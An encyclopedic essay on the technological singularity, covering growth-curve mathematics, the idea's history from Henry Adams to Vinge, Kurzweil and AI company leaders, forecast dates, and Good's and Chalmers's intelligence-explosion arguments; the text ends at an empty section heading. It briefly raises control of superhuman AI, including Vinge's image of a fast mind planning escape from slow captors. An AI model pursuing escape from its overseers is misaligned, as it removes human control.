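# The technological singularity: its history, and whether intelligence or something else should define it

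## What a singularity is in mathematics and in forecasts about technology

The technological singularity is a forecast turning point after which technology would change the world so fast that human affairs could not go on as before. Most versions of the forecast give artificial intelligence (AI) a leading role, but forecasters disagree about what would have to grow, or fail, for the singularity to occur: machine intelligence, the general pace of technology, economic output, or people's ability to foresee and control events. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad defines the hypothesis broadly enough to cover most of these views. On his definition, a singularity hypothesis is a claim that the growth of a particular quantity will accelerate and that this acceleration will lead to a break in human history. Much of the disagreement is over which quantity to choose,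 but the mathematics of accelerating growth is the same for all of them.

### How the word reached technology

A mathematical singularity is a point at which a function lacks some property that it has everywhere nearby. A simple example is 1/x, which equals 10 at x = 0.1 and 1,000 at x = 0.001. It grows without limit as x shrinks toward zero, and at zero it has no value. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity*, an equation that goes to infinity in this way stops giving physically meaningful results. Physicists adopted the word for the centre of a black hole, where, according to theory, the whole mass is compressed into a point of infinite density. The event horizon is a boundary at some distance around that centre. Nothing inside it can escape the black hole's gravity, not even light, so someone outside cannot see in.

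Forecasters borrowed the term from both mathematics and physics. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, described a point at which people must discard their old models. In slides for a later lecture, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) explained that the word draws on the mathematical idea of a place where some regularity breaks down, though nothing there need become infinite. (The graph of |x|, two straight lines that meet in a sharp corner at zero, is finite everywhere but has no slope at the corner.) The word also draws on the idea in physics of a place where the rules change and what lies beyond is harder to know.

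The black-hole image combines two ideas that should be kept separate, an infinity at the centre and a horizon that hides the interior. Forecasters thinking of the centre expect some curve to shoot upward, while those thinking of the horizon expect a limit on foresight, and neither expectation implies the other. In the *Epilogue* to *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) prefers the horizon. He reasons that because physicists have learned a good deal about the inside of black holes without visiting one, people today should be able to work out something about life after the singularity.

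### Growth curves

Let A stand for the quantity that grows, and leave open for now what it is. A standard model of its growth is

dA/dt = kA^p

The left side is the speed at which A increases. On the right, k is a constant, and p, the growth exponent, determines how much A's current size helps it grow. When A doubles, the speed is multiplied by 2^p. The philosopher Toby Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that economists often use this form (Ord writes r for the exponent).

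If A starts at 1 and k is 0.1 a year, all the curves start growing at the same rate and differ only in p.

When p = 0, growth is linear. A gains 0.1 every year regardless of its size and takes ten years to reach 2. When p = 1, the growth rate is proportional to A, so growth is exponential, with a constant doubling time. Here A doubles about every 7 years and reaches 2.7 in year 10. When p is between 0 and 1, A grows faster than linearly but slower than exponentially.

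With p = 2 the solution is a hyperbola, A = 1/(1 − 0.1t). A reaches 2 in year 5, 10 in year 9 and 100 in year 9.9, and becomes infinite in year 10. The first doubling takes 5 years, the second 2.5 and the third 1.25, with each taking half as long as the one before. The infinitely many doublings take exactly ten years in total, so A passes every finite level before then. A finite-time singularity is a date at which a quantity in a model becomes infinite.

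In this model, every p above 1 has such a date. If A starts at 1, the date is 1/(k(p − 1)), which is year 5 for p = 3, year 20 for p = 1.5 and year 100 for p = 1.1. The date moves later without limit as p falls towards 1. Exponential growth, at p = 1, is the fastest growth in the model that has no such date.

In double-exponential growth, which no value of p produces, the growth rate itself grows exponentially. If A starts at 1 with the same growth rate of 0.1 a year, and that rate compounds at 0.1 a year, A reaches 5.6 in year 10, about 595 in year 20 and about 194 million in year 30, but it is finite at every date. Double-exponential and hyperbolic growth are both super-exponential, meaning that they eventually overtake every exponential, but only hyperbolic growth has a finite-time singularity. Ord describes a family of curves between exponential and hyperbolic growth, and they matter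 for when self-improvement can run away.

| Year | Linear (p = 0) | Exponential (p = 1) | Double-exponential | Hyperbolic (p = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 9 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 1.99 | 2.7 | 5.4 | 100 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.7 | 5.6 | infinite |
| 20 | 3 | 7.4 | 595 | – |
| 30 | 4 | 20 | 194 million | – |

After one year the exponential is at 1.105 and the hyperbola at 1.111; after two years they are at 1.22 and 1.25. Slightly noisy data from those two years would make the curves hard to tell apart, even though the hyperbola goes to infinity eight years later.

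### Why an exponential has no special date

No point on an exponential curve marks the start of an explosion, although in everyday speech "exponential" often means "about to explode". Once rescaled, every stretch of the curve has the same shape as any other stretch of the same length. In the example, A grows by a factor of 2.7 from year 0 to year 10, and by the same factor from year 40 to year 50. Moving seven years along the curve roughly doubles every value and changes nothing else.

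This is a problem for a popular way of dating the singularity. *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of the same book (Kurzweil, 2005), describes a "knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable, soon before it turns explosive. Where the knee appears on a chart depends on where the chart ends. The curve in the example always reaches a tenth of the chart's height 23 years before the right-hand edge, so the take-off seems to come around year 27 if the chart ends in year 50, and around year 77 if it ends in year 100.

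An exponential can still have a critical date if something outside it sets a threshold, as in Kurzweil's parable of the lily pads. The pads double every few days. While they cover less than 1 percent of a lake, the owner sees no danger, but seven doublings later they cover all of it. The size of the lake determines the day this happens. Kurzweil in effect proposes a threshold for technology too, the point at which growth rates, though still finite, would be so extreme that the changes would look like a rupture in history to humans who had not enhanced their own biology. Anyone who wants to define the singularity by an exponential needs to say what the threshold is and how high it is.

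The date at which a hyperbola becomes infinite depends only on the curve, not on any outside limit. An observer who measured the p = 2 curve in year 5 and another who measured it in year 9 would both calculate that it becomes infinite in year 10.

### Models that fit for a while and then break

Hardly anyone who works with such curves expects a real quantity to become infinite, and Ord is not sure that anybody in the field does. In *Models of Technological Singularity* (2010), a survey of the mathematical models, Anders Sandberg names only one possible exception, the physicist Frank Tipler's theory of an infinite store of information at the end of a collapsing universe. Kurzweil gives the entire universe a finite capacity of about 10^90 calculations a second. In an appendix to his book he derives hyperbolic growth, as the blog post *singularity as phase transition* (2011) points out, but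 he sets it aside because infinite knowledge is hard to reconcile with finite matter.

In 2007 the economists Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen argued that in any plausible model, knowledge must never become infinite at a finite date or start from nothing at a finite date in the past. An exponent above 1 produces a finite-time singularity and so fails the first test, and an exponent below 1 fails the second, which leaves only exponential growth. Sandberg replies that these tests are too strict, because a highly simplified model of a complicated process need not hold for all time. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity also contain singularities. Physicists take these to mark the limits of the theories and still use the theories elsewhere.

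Sandberg has the stronger argument, as a small change to the worked example shows. Multiplying the right side of the equation by (1 − A/1000) gives the p = 2 curve a ceiling of 1,000, so growth slows as A comes near it and A never becomes infinite. For most of the decade the new curve is almost impossible to distinguish from the old one. It reaches 10 just after year 9 and 100 at year 9.95. At year 10 it stands at about 185, a month later it passes 900, and then it levels off. A process with a finite limit has taken nine years to grow tenfold and thirteen months to grow ninetyfold after that. Ord makes the general point that a hyperbola may be accurate over a very wide range of sizes even if it is accurate for only a short time. The singularity in the equation then shows that some other factor must take over before the date of the singularity, but not what that factor is or how high A will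 have climbed by then.

### Superintelligence and self-improvement

Three more terms are needed when the quantity A is the ability of machines. Superintelligence is a mind that far surpasses the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, defines it in much the same way. The term describes a level of ability, which a machine might reach quickly or slowly. The definition does not specify how to measure the gap between such a mind and the best humans. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* argues that Bostrom uses three different conceptions of intelligence in his book.

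Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same. Ord applies the term whether humans still do almost all of the work or AI does all of it, and even when the gains soon taper off.

An intelligence explosion, a runaway rise in machine intelligence, is one possible result of that process. The name comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who argued for the idea in 1965. He considered a machine that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Ord observes that Good leaves one step unstated, which is that the process repeats, with each system building a more able successor. In the growth model, the exponent p measures how strongly a gain in ability speeds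 up the next gain. If p is below 1, the systems still improve themselves, but each doubling takes longer than the last, so there is no explosion.

### Bostrom's three claims

Forecasts of the singularity usually combine three claims, which Bostrom separates in *Singularity and Predictability* (1998), a short comment on Vinge. Verticality is the claim that technological development will at some point become extremely fast. Superintelligence is the claim that someone will create superhuman artificial intelligence. Unpredictability is the claim that beyond some point people today can predict nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics.

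Each of these could be true without the others. Sandberg's survey gives an example of superintelligence without verticality, in which human intelligence stays level while machine intelligence rises along a straight line and eventually passes it. Nothing accelerates, though the crossing might still surprise people, because they notice differences near the human level more readily than differences far below it. Some economic models have verticality without superintelligence. In these models, a larger population of ordinary humans has more ideas, the ideas support a larger population, and the equations reach a singularity in finite time. Unpredictability can occur without either superintelligence or verticality. In a market model by Kay Hammacher, also in the survey, prices can become chaotic, so that tiny errors in the starting figures grow exponentially and soon ruin any forecast.

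Bostrom thought that Vinge believed all three claims but had not made clear which of them belonged to the definition. If the machines came and the change was sudden, but people had foreseen the outcome quite well, it was unclear whether there would have been no singularity or Vinge would only have been mistaken about its nature. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but one worth settling so that people do not talk past one another. Vinge (1998) made two main points in his reply, *Singularity*. He wrote that superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues, and that its existence would bring forms of progress that are harder to understand than those of the past. These points omit speed and make a much weaker claim about unpredictability, since something can be "harder to understand" without it being true that "nothing can be predicted".

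The rival views start from different claims. Followers of Good treat the growth of intelligence as the singularity itself and think sudden change would probably follow. Kurzweil starts from verticality and sees intelligent machines as the latest stage of an acceleration that began long before computers. Some economists also start from verticality, but they look for it in output and population, which have long historical records. Others place the singularity at the prediction horizon, beyond which people today cannot usefully foresee events, or at the point where humans lose control of events. Some critics think the word has gathered so many meanings that people should stop using it.

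## How the idea spread from Vinge and Kurzweil to the AI companies

The earliest forecasts that resemble the singularity were about power and the pace of invention. Forecasts about machine intelligence followed in the 1960s, and since the 1980s people have used the word "singularity" for both kinds.

### Forerunners

In *A Law of Acceleration*, a chapter of his autobiography dated 1904, the American historian Henry Adams measured progress by world coal output, which had doubled roughly every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He checked this rate against steamships. A traveller in 1905 could cross the ocean with 30,000 horsepower, and halving that every ten years gives 234 horsepower for 1835, which Adams considered accurate enough. For the eighteenth century he allowed a doubling time of 25 or 50 years. The doubling time had therefore shrunk, so growth was faster than exponential. He concluded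 that any American alive in 2000 would know how to control unlimited power, and that the human mind, which had so far adapted to each new force, "would need to jump".

The political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) point out in *Making AI Inevitable* that most histories of the singularity leave Adams out. They say he later extended the law to thought, and that in 1909 he expected the curve of progress to become a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest.

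The word "singularity" comes from *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958), an obituary by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. He recalled a conversation with von Neumann, his friend, about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live, which seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which people could no longer live as they had before. Ulam gives the subject one sentence and does not make clear which of them chose the word. The sentence does not mention thinking machines. That is a little surprising, since von Neumann spent his last years on computing, automata and the nervous system, but one remembered sentence is weak evidence of what they discussed.

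In 1965, I. J. Good argued that machine intelligence could undergo runaway growth. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine" before the end of the twentieth century. He did not use the word "singularity".

### Vinge, 1982 to 1993

Vernor Vinge used Ulam's word, "singularity", for the change that Good expected machine intelligence to cause. In a 2001 interview, Vinge dated his first use of "technological singularity" to a scientific panel in 1982. He said it had occurred to him there that once a human-equivalent intelligence existed, the creative impetus would no longer come from people, and what followed would be in some sense unknowable. He then wrote a piece of about 900 words for the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni*, which his own list of writings, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, describes as his first attempt at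 the subject in print. In it he forecast that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that the world would then pass far beyond human understanding.

Vinge also complained, as a novelist, that realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future had become impossible. He said a writer setting a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to slow progress enough to keep the world intelligible.

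In his novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), Vinge avoided the problem another way. The characters sit out long stretches of time inside impenetrable force fields and come out to find that the rest of humanity has vanished. Nobody knows why, and a singularity is one possible explanation. Since the survivors all missed the event, Vinge did not have to describe it. He added in an afterword that the whole species was very unlikely to vanish so cleanly.

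Other writers soon loosened the definition. Marc Stiegler's story *The Gentle Seduction*, which the magazine *Analog* printed in April 1989, credits the singularity to Vinge. But the character who explains it doesn't mention superhuman intelligence and describes a time when technology changes so fast that trying to keep up overwhelms people.

Vinge presented the paper that made the idea widely known, *Technological Singularity* (1993), at a NASA symposium that March. He wrote that von Neumann seemed to have been thinking of normal progress, whereas he saw superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity. Without it, he argued, people would get a glut of technology that they never properly absorbed. He thought superhuman intelligence might come from a computer program, large computer networks together with their users, very close links between people and computers, or biological improvements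 to the human brain.

All of these routes except the biological one depend on better hardware, and hardware had improved at a steady rate for decades. Vinge used that trend to forecast greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such predictions for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

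Vinge's paper argued that every advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that a government which forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first. Fisher and Severini identify this as the one new argument since 1983. Vinge concluded from it that if the singularity can happen, it will. He was less certain that it can. Most participants at a 1992 workshop on thinking machines had accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, which could mean that the computers of the day fell short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. In that case, Vinge wrote, hardware would start to level off in the early 2000s and there might never be a singularity.

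### The Extropians and the 1998 debate

During the 1990s the idea's most devoted audience was on the email lists of the Extropians. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *a double feature on the extropians*, describes them as libertarian transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. It names Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as prominent members. In 1994 the magazine *Science Fiction Eye* mocked the enthusiasm as an illness whose victims talked excitedly about the Singularity and thought it pointless to work in "doomed" industries such as microelectronics.

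Hanson thought conversations about the singularity ranged too widely for anyone to examine a single point properly. To get a better discussion, he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge (Hanson 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). He invited Good, Moravec, Marvin Minsky and Freeman Dyson, but none of those four took part. Thirteen people wrote comments, and Vinge answered them. From 6 to 20 September 1998, anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians' list.

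In Vinge's earlier conversations, most doubters had denied that anyone could build a human-equivalent mind. This group mostly accepted that it was possible, but disputed the claim that people could know nothing about what superhuman minds would do. Vinge's intuition still favoured that claim, but he fell back on a milder one, that progress would become harder to understand. Peter McCluskey, who feared that the word "singularity" encouraged apocalyptic thinking, had proposed "the transcendence" instead. Vinge liked the suggestion and agreed that the greatest weakness of "singularity" was probably the implication that something becomes infinite.

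In one reply, he imagined an analyst in 2050 explaining why it had been obvious all along that no singularity could happen. He thought the most likely barrier was a limit on software, which he called Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law. Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. Under the Counterpoint, the best achievable software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Each tenfold gain in hardware would then add the same fixed amount, so exponential growth in hardware would produce only linear growth in what computers can do.

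Vinge suggested watching how engineers built large systems. If the work remained deterministic engineering, he would bet on the Counterpoint. If engineers turned to unpredictable methods that resembled biology, the singularity was probably coming, and in ten or fifteen years animal terms might best describe the most powerful systems. He called this errant speculation, but it has held up well. About fourteen years later, neural networks, which learn from examples and don't need a programmer to write their rules, began to dominate AI research.

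Near the end of the two weeks, Vinge ranked the possible outcomes. He put a "very hard takeoff" first, meaning an extremely rapid rise to superhuman ability. Second was no singularity, because people would fail to manage the complexity of their software. Hanson gave up. Lorrey (1998), in *Re*, a reply to the list, quotes him admitting that he was wrong to assume Vinge had a specific enough concept to debate. To Hanson, Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". The complaint is harsh but largely right, since Vinge had named a cause without giving a way to measure it or a threshold it had to reach.

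Yudkowsky's comment was the most fervent of the thirteen. He defined the singularity as runaway positive feedback, either between technology and intelligence or within a program that rewrote itself. He owned T-shirts that read "Singularity 2005" and explained that the date was a target, not a prediction. In March 1999 a mailing list opened for people who shared this attitude. According to its announcement, *LIST* (1999), these "Singularitarians" wanted to bring about the singularity as fast as possible, and the list's rules excluded futuristic debate in favour of practical efforts.

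### Kurzweil's two dates

Ray Kurzweil reached a far larger public, but his "law of accelerating returns" is a claim about technology as a whole, measured mainly by computing power. He gave his first date in 1999, the year of his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. According to *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina* (Orf, 2026), he forecast then that human-level AI would arrive in 2029, once computers were fast enough.

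*The Singularity Is Near* (2005) added the second date, 2045. An exponential curve has no special date, so Kurzweil had to choose a threshold. According to *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, by the research group AI Impacts, he chose the point at which the computing capacity people produce each year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005, which he projected for the mid-2040s. He rejected an earlier date because he thought the events of the early 2030s would not yet expand human intelligence profoundly enough. The date therefore depends on both a trend in computing and a judgement about how much change counts as profound.

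Kurzweil has kept the date of 2045 but changed his description of what will happen then. In a radio interview, WNYC Studios' *The Future Brain*, he said that the overall intelligence of the human and machine civilisation will have grown a billionfold by 2045. According to the publisher's summary of his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, AI will pass human level by the end of the 2020s and become superintelligent in the 2030s, and by 2045 people who connect their brains to it will enhance their intelligence a millionfold. These are different measures, so the figures need not agree. Still, a billionfold increase takes about ten more doublings than a millionfold one, which would add a decade on a trend that doubled every year. Because Kurzweil has kept to 2045 under both descriptions, the date looks less like the output of a calculation than it did in 2005. itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára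 nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026) reported that in September 2026 he still held to both his date for human-level AI and 2045.

Kurzweil put the accuracy of his own predictions at 86 percent in 2010, but some independent estimates are much lower, as *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) notes. The economist John Quiggin reviewed *The Singularity Is Near* sceptically in 2005 and reposted the review as *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), adding a subtitle that says superhuman AI, like fusion power, is 20 years away. That joke applies more to the field than to Kurzweil, whose date for human-level AI was thirty years away when he announced it and is now three years away, so his forecast can soon be tested.

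### Institutes with the word in their names

In 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to speed up the creation of superhuman AI. Within a few years he came to fear that such a system might be disastrous by default, and the institute turned to making it safe. From 2006 to 2012 it ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, where followers of Good, Vinge and Kurzweil could all speak.

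Yudkowsky argued in 2007 that Kurzweil, Good and Vinge had defined the singularity in incompatible ways. Kurzweil extended present trends smoothly past the arrival of superhuman minds. Good had expected progress to accelerate sharply at that point, and Vinge had expected forecasts to stop working there.

In 2009 Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis, the founder of the X Prize, set up Singularity University, an unaccredited private institute with a ten-week graduate programme and shorter courses for executives. Its stated mission was to teach leaders to apply "exponential technologies" to humanity's great problems. People confused it with the older Singularity Institute, which was closer to Good's argument and focused on machine intelligence rather than fast-moving technology in general. In December 2012 the institute sold the Singularity Summit to Singularity University and agreed to change its own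 name to end the confusion. It has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute since January 2013.

### Why researchers changed their vocabulary

Fisher and Severini attribute the wider retreat to the religious flavour the word had taken on. Kurzweil had traced his law back to the beginning of the universe, called the singularity humanity's destiny and described the spread of order as the purpose of technological change. Many critics accused him of preaching, and other writers who expected great things of AI began to distance themselves. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) rejects the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil and relies on expert surveys for its dates. Mustafa Suleyman, now head of Microsoft AI, avoided the label in *The Coming Wave* (2023) but still forecast that exponential progress would transform society.

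People avoided the word "singularity" partly out of embarrassment and partly because the replacement terms were more useful. "Singularity" had covered several claims, whereas "superintelligence" and "intelligence explosion" each have a narrower meaning. "Takeoff", which the Extropians were already using in 1998, refers to the passage from roughly human-level machines to far more capable ones, and it can be hard (fast) or soft (slow). A researcher can use these words to argue that takeoff will last ten years without taking a position on whether the world afterwards is knowable. Economists who study AI avoided the old vocabulary for their own reasons and wrote about productivity, wages and growth.

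Fisher and Severini doubt that the thinking changed as much as the words did. Their main evidence is four polls that Bostrom relied on, which he and the philosopher Vincent Müller ran in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave even odds of human-level AI by some date between 2040 and 2050. Only 31 percent of the people Bostrom and Müller approached answered, and about 68 percent of the respondents came from conferences the two had organised, where believers in human-level AI were probably over-represented. Fisher and Severini suspect that the expert opinion Bostrom relied on was really the singularitarians' own expectations. They do not show that this happened, but the sample could not rule it out.

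### What AI researchers made of it

A better sample came from a survey, published in 2017, of researchers who had presented work in 2015 at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Respondents rated how likely it was that a specific version of Good's argument was broadly correct. In this version, AI systems do nearly all research and development, and the resulting feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. Twelve percent said this was quite likely, 17 percent said likely, 21 percent about even, 24 percent unlikely and 26 percent quite unlikely.

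So 29 percent leaned towards the argument and 50 percent against it, which is a sceptical response but far from a dismissal. The question was about runaway growth in the speed of technological progress, not in intelligence, and it set a short time limit. A researcher who expected superintelligence to emerge over twenty years should therefore have answered "unlikely".

New groups of researchers answered the same question in the 2022 and 2023 rounds of the survey, and each time a majority gave the argument at least an even chance of being right. Their forecasts of dates changed more. In 2022, the combined forecast gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2060. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, that date moved up to 2047.

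### The word returns

Company leaders began using the word "singularity" again in 2025. That January Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote online that he was "near the singularity; unclear which side", and in June he published an essay called *The Gentle Singularity*. In 2026 Elon Musk, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and others said that the singularity had begun, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that humanity was in its foothills.

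Altman's emphasis seems to have shifted from accelerating technological progress to superhuman intelligence. In a 2021 essay, which Fisher and Severini quote, he wrote, much as Kurzweil had, that technological progress follows an exponential curve. Sanders reports in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (2026) that in December 2026 Altman placed the world "on the eve of the singularity". He talked about models becoming much smarter than people, and about how hard it is to have an intuition for what such models could do or how quickly. He wanted limits on how far AI may get ahead of people, so that they can still understand and predict the future. This is close to what Vinge wrote in 1983, that superhuman intelligence would leave people unable to foresee what comes next.

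### Predicted dates

| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Date | As of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henry Adams | 1909 | Progress becomes a straight line to infinity | By 2025 | Missed |
| I. J. Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more probable than not | By 2000 | Missed |
| Hans Moravec | 1988 | Supercomputers with human-level intelligence | By 2010 | The computing power arrived in time, the intelligence did not. In 1998 Moravec moved human-level AI to 2040 |
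| Vernor Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Window still open |
| Ray Kurzweil | 1999 | Human-level AI | 2029 | Not yet due, and Kurzweil stands by it |
| Ray Kurzweil | 2005 | The singularity | 2045 | Not yet due, and Kurzweil stands by it |
| Respondents to the polls by Müller and Bostrom | 2012–2013 | Even odds of human-level AI | 2040 to 2050 | Not yet due |

The forecasts that have already failed did so for different reasons. Adams relied on a single trend, the doubling of coal output every ten years, which later slowed. If it had continued, output would now be about 6,000 times its 1900 level, but it is roughly ten times that level. Moravec's trend held, and the fastest supercomputers passed his estimate of the brain's computing power well before 2010, but nobody yet knew how to write the software. Vinge had allowed for that in 1993, when he warned that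 the software would probably take many false starts and that thinking machines might have to wait for hardware substantially more powerful than the brain. This is one reason his forecast extends to 2030, a year after Kurzweil's first date.

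## The view that growth in intelligence defines the singularity

People who define the singularity by intelligence start from the claim that technology comes from intelligence. Yudkowsky (2007) says that a technology that produces minds smarter than the smartest living humans therefore "closes the loop", because those minds can build better technology for raising intelligence, and so on. The argument applies to human enhancement as well as AI. Yudkowsky thinks people with computers wired to their brains would probably use the extra intelligence to design the next generation of brain implants.

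Earlier inventions also helped people to invent. Even in 1993, Vinge guessed that someone with a doctorate and a good workstation could get top marks on any written intelligence test. Writing, science and computers did not set off an intelligence explosion, according to *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), because they left the brain as it was. People reinvested the gains from farming, science and computing in many things, but they could not use them to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or improve the basic algorithms that neurons run. An AI could do the equivalent of all three. If history sped up as much as it did while brains stayed the same, Yudkowsky argues, growth should be much steeper once brains can improve too.

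### Good's argument in steps

Good's original argument takes up three sentences of a long paper. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on.
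5. So once an ultraintelligent machine exists, there will be an intelligence explosion, which will leave human intelligence far behind.

Good added that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The famous passage only implies step 4, but Good comes close to stating it in the abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where he says that ultraintelligent machines will design all later machines, on principles he does not try to guess.

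The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) gives the reasoning for step 4 in *The Singularity*. Suppose people build the most intelligent machine they can, and it is more intelligent than they are. It is then a better designer than they are, so it can design a machine more intelligent than any machine people can build, including itself. Its successor can do the same, and so can every machine after that.

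Good's argument shows that each machine can outdo the last, but not by how much. If the first gain is 10 percent, the second 5 percent, the third 2.5 percent and so on, the machines keep improving but never get more than about 21 percent above the starting point. An explosion needs gains that do not shrink like this, and Good gave no reason to expect them.

### Faster minds and better minds

Vinge called superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity and argued for its importance by an analogy with evolution. Animals can adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests a solution only by whether the animals that use it survive. Humans can simulate the results of an action in their heads before taking it, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would make the future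 as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals.

Vinge distinguished two ways of being superhuman. "Weak superhumanity" is a mind like a human one that runs faster. He argued that even this would be hard to contain, asking readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly than they do. The prisoner would have about 19,000 years to plan an escape for every week the captors experienced. "Strong superhumanity" is a better kind of mind, and Vinge found it hard to say what that would be like. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. A millionfold speed-up would fit those thousand years into under nine hours, but the dog would presumably still have only the thoughts a dog can have.

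Vinge believed that the best guesses about the world after the singularity would come from thinking about strong superhumanity, but his evolutionary analogy better supports the weak kind. Humans overtook natural selection because they had a new ability that made them faster, not because they ran an animal's mind at a higher speed. The machines in the analogy only use that same human ability faster.

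The philosopher Max More made this point in the 1998 debate on Vinge's ideas. He did not doubt that human-level AI would come, and he agreed that making it think faster would be easy. But he argued that human-level minds already exist, and that human cognitive scientists have not made anyone much smarter. Without fundamentally better ideas about intelligence, faster thinking would not make a major difference. He thought a few very fast thinkers would hardly change the world, while millions working together would bring rapid progress but no radical break. More expected superintelligence eventually, perhaps after years, decades or even centuries of further work.

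Chalmers describes a "speed explosion", in which faster computing alone could in theory produce runaway growth, and treats it as logically independent of the intelligence explosion. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of designers' work, and the designers are programs running on the newest computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If each generation is also 10 percent more intelligent than the last, intelligence passes every finite level within the same four years. Chalmers expects physical limits to stop this, but thinks human minds are probably nowhere near those limits.

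### Chalmers's reconstruction

Chalmers used three levels of ability to turn Good's passage into an argument that people could check premise by premise. What he calls AI is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

1. There will be AI before long, meaning within centuries.
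2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, meaning within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, again within decades.

It follows that there will be AI++, or superintelligence. Each premise has the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems.

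Chalmers gives two main reasons for the first premise. The brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to do it faster. Some philosophers, including John Searle, object that a machine could behave just like a person without understanding anything. Chalmers replies that for this argument he can measure intelligence by behaviour alone, because a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

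The second premise depends on how people first make AI. They need what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that is easy to improve to produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation has a similar limit, since beyond a certain point, copying a brain more exactly does not make the copy more intelligent. Machine learning is a better candidate, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Chalmers thinks that even if the first AI came from a method that was not extendible, it would help people find an extendible one.

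For the third premise, he numbers the generations. AI₁ is the first AI+, AI₀ is whoever created it, and each system builds the next. If every generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the one before, and AI++ requires a hundred times human intelligence, then 49 generations are enough. (Chalmers uses both figures only as illustrations. The argument also needs a sensible scale, since on a logarithmic one the same progress could look slow.)

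This works only if gains in intelligence always bring at least proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and considers it the most crucial assumption in the argument. He is right, because it provides the support that Good's step 4 lacked. The thesis fails if intelligence has a ceiling not far above the human level, if returns diminish, or if being more intelligent does not make a system a better designer. Even so, none of the 26 commentaries that a journal published on the paper concentrated on the thesis, and Chalmers expressed mild disappointment about that in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012).

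He also shows that a weak version of the thesis is enough for the argument. The thesis has to hold for only one type of system that people can build, over enough generations to reach superintelligence, rather than for every possible mind or for ever. The ability that grows could also be something other than general intelligence, such as programming skill, if better programmers could write programs that were even better at programming, and if other important abilities rose along with it.

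Chalmers's defeaters include wars, resource shortages and, most likely in his view, decisions not to proceed. Governments might ban the research, or AI+ systems might see that creating successors was against their interests. When he raised a ban with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, the consensus was that the United States would not impose one, because a foreign power would then be more likely to develop the technology first.

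### Whether each gain can produce the next

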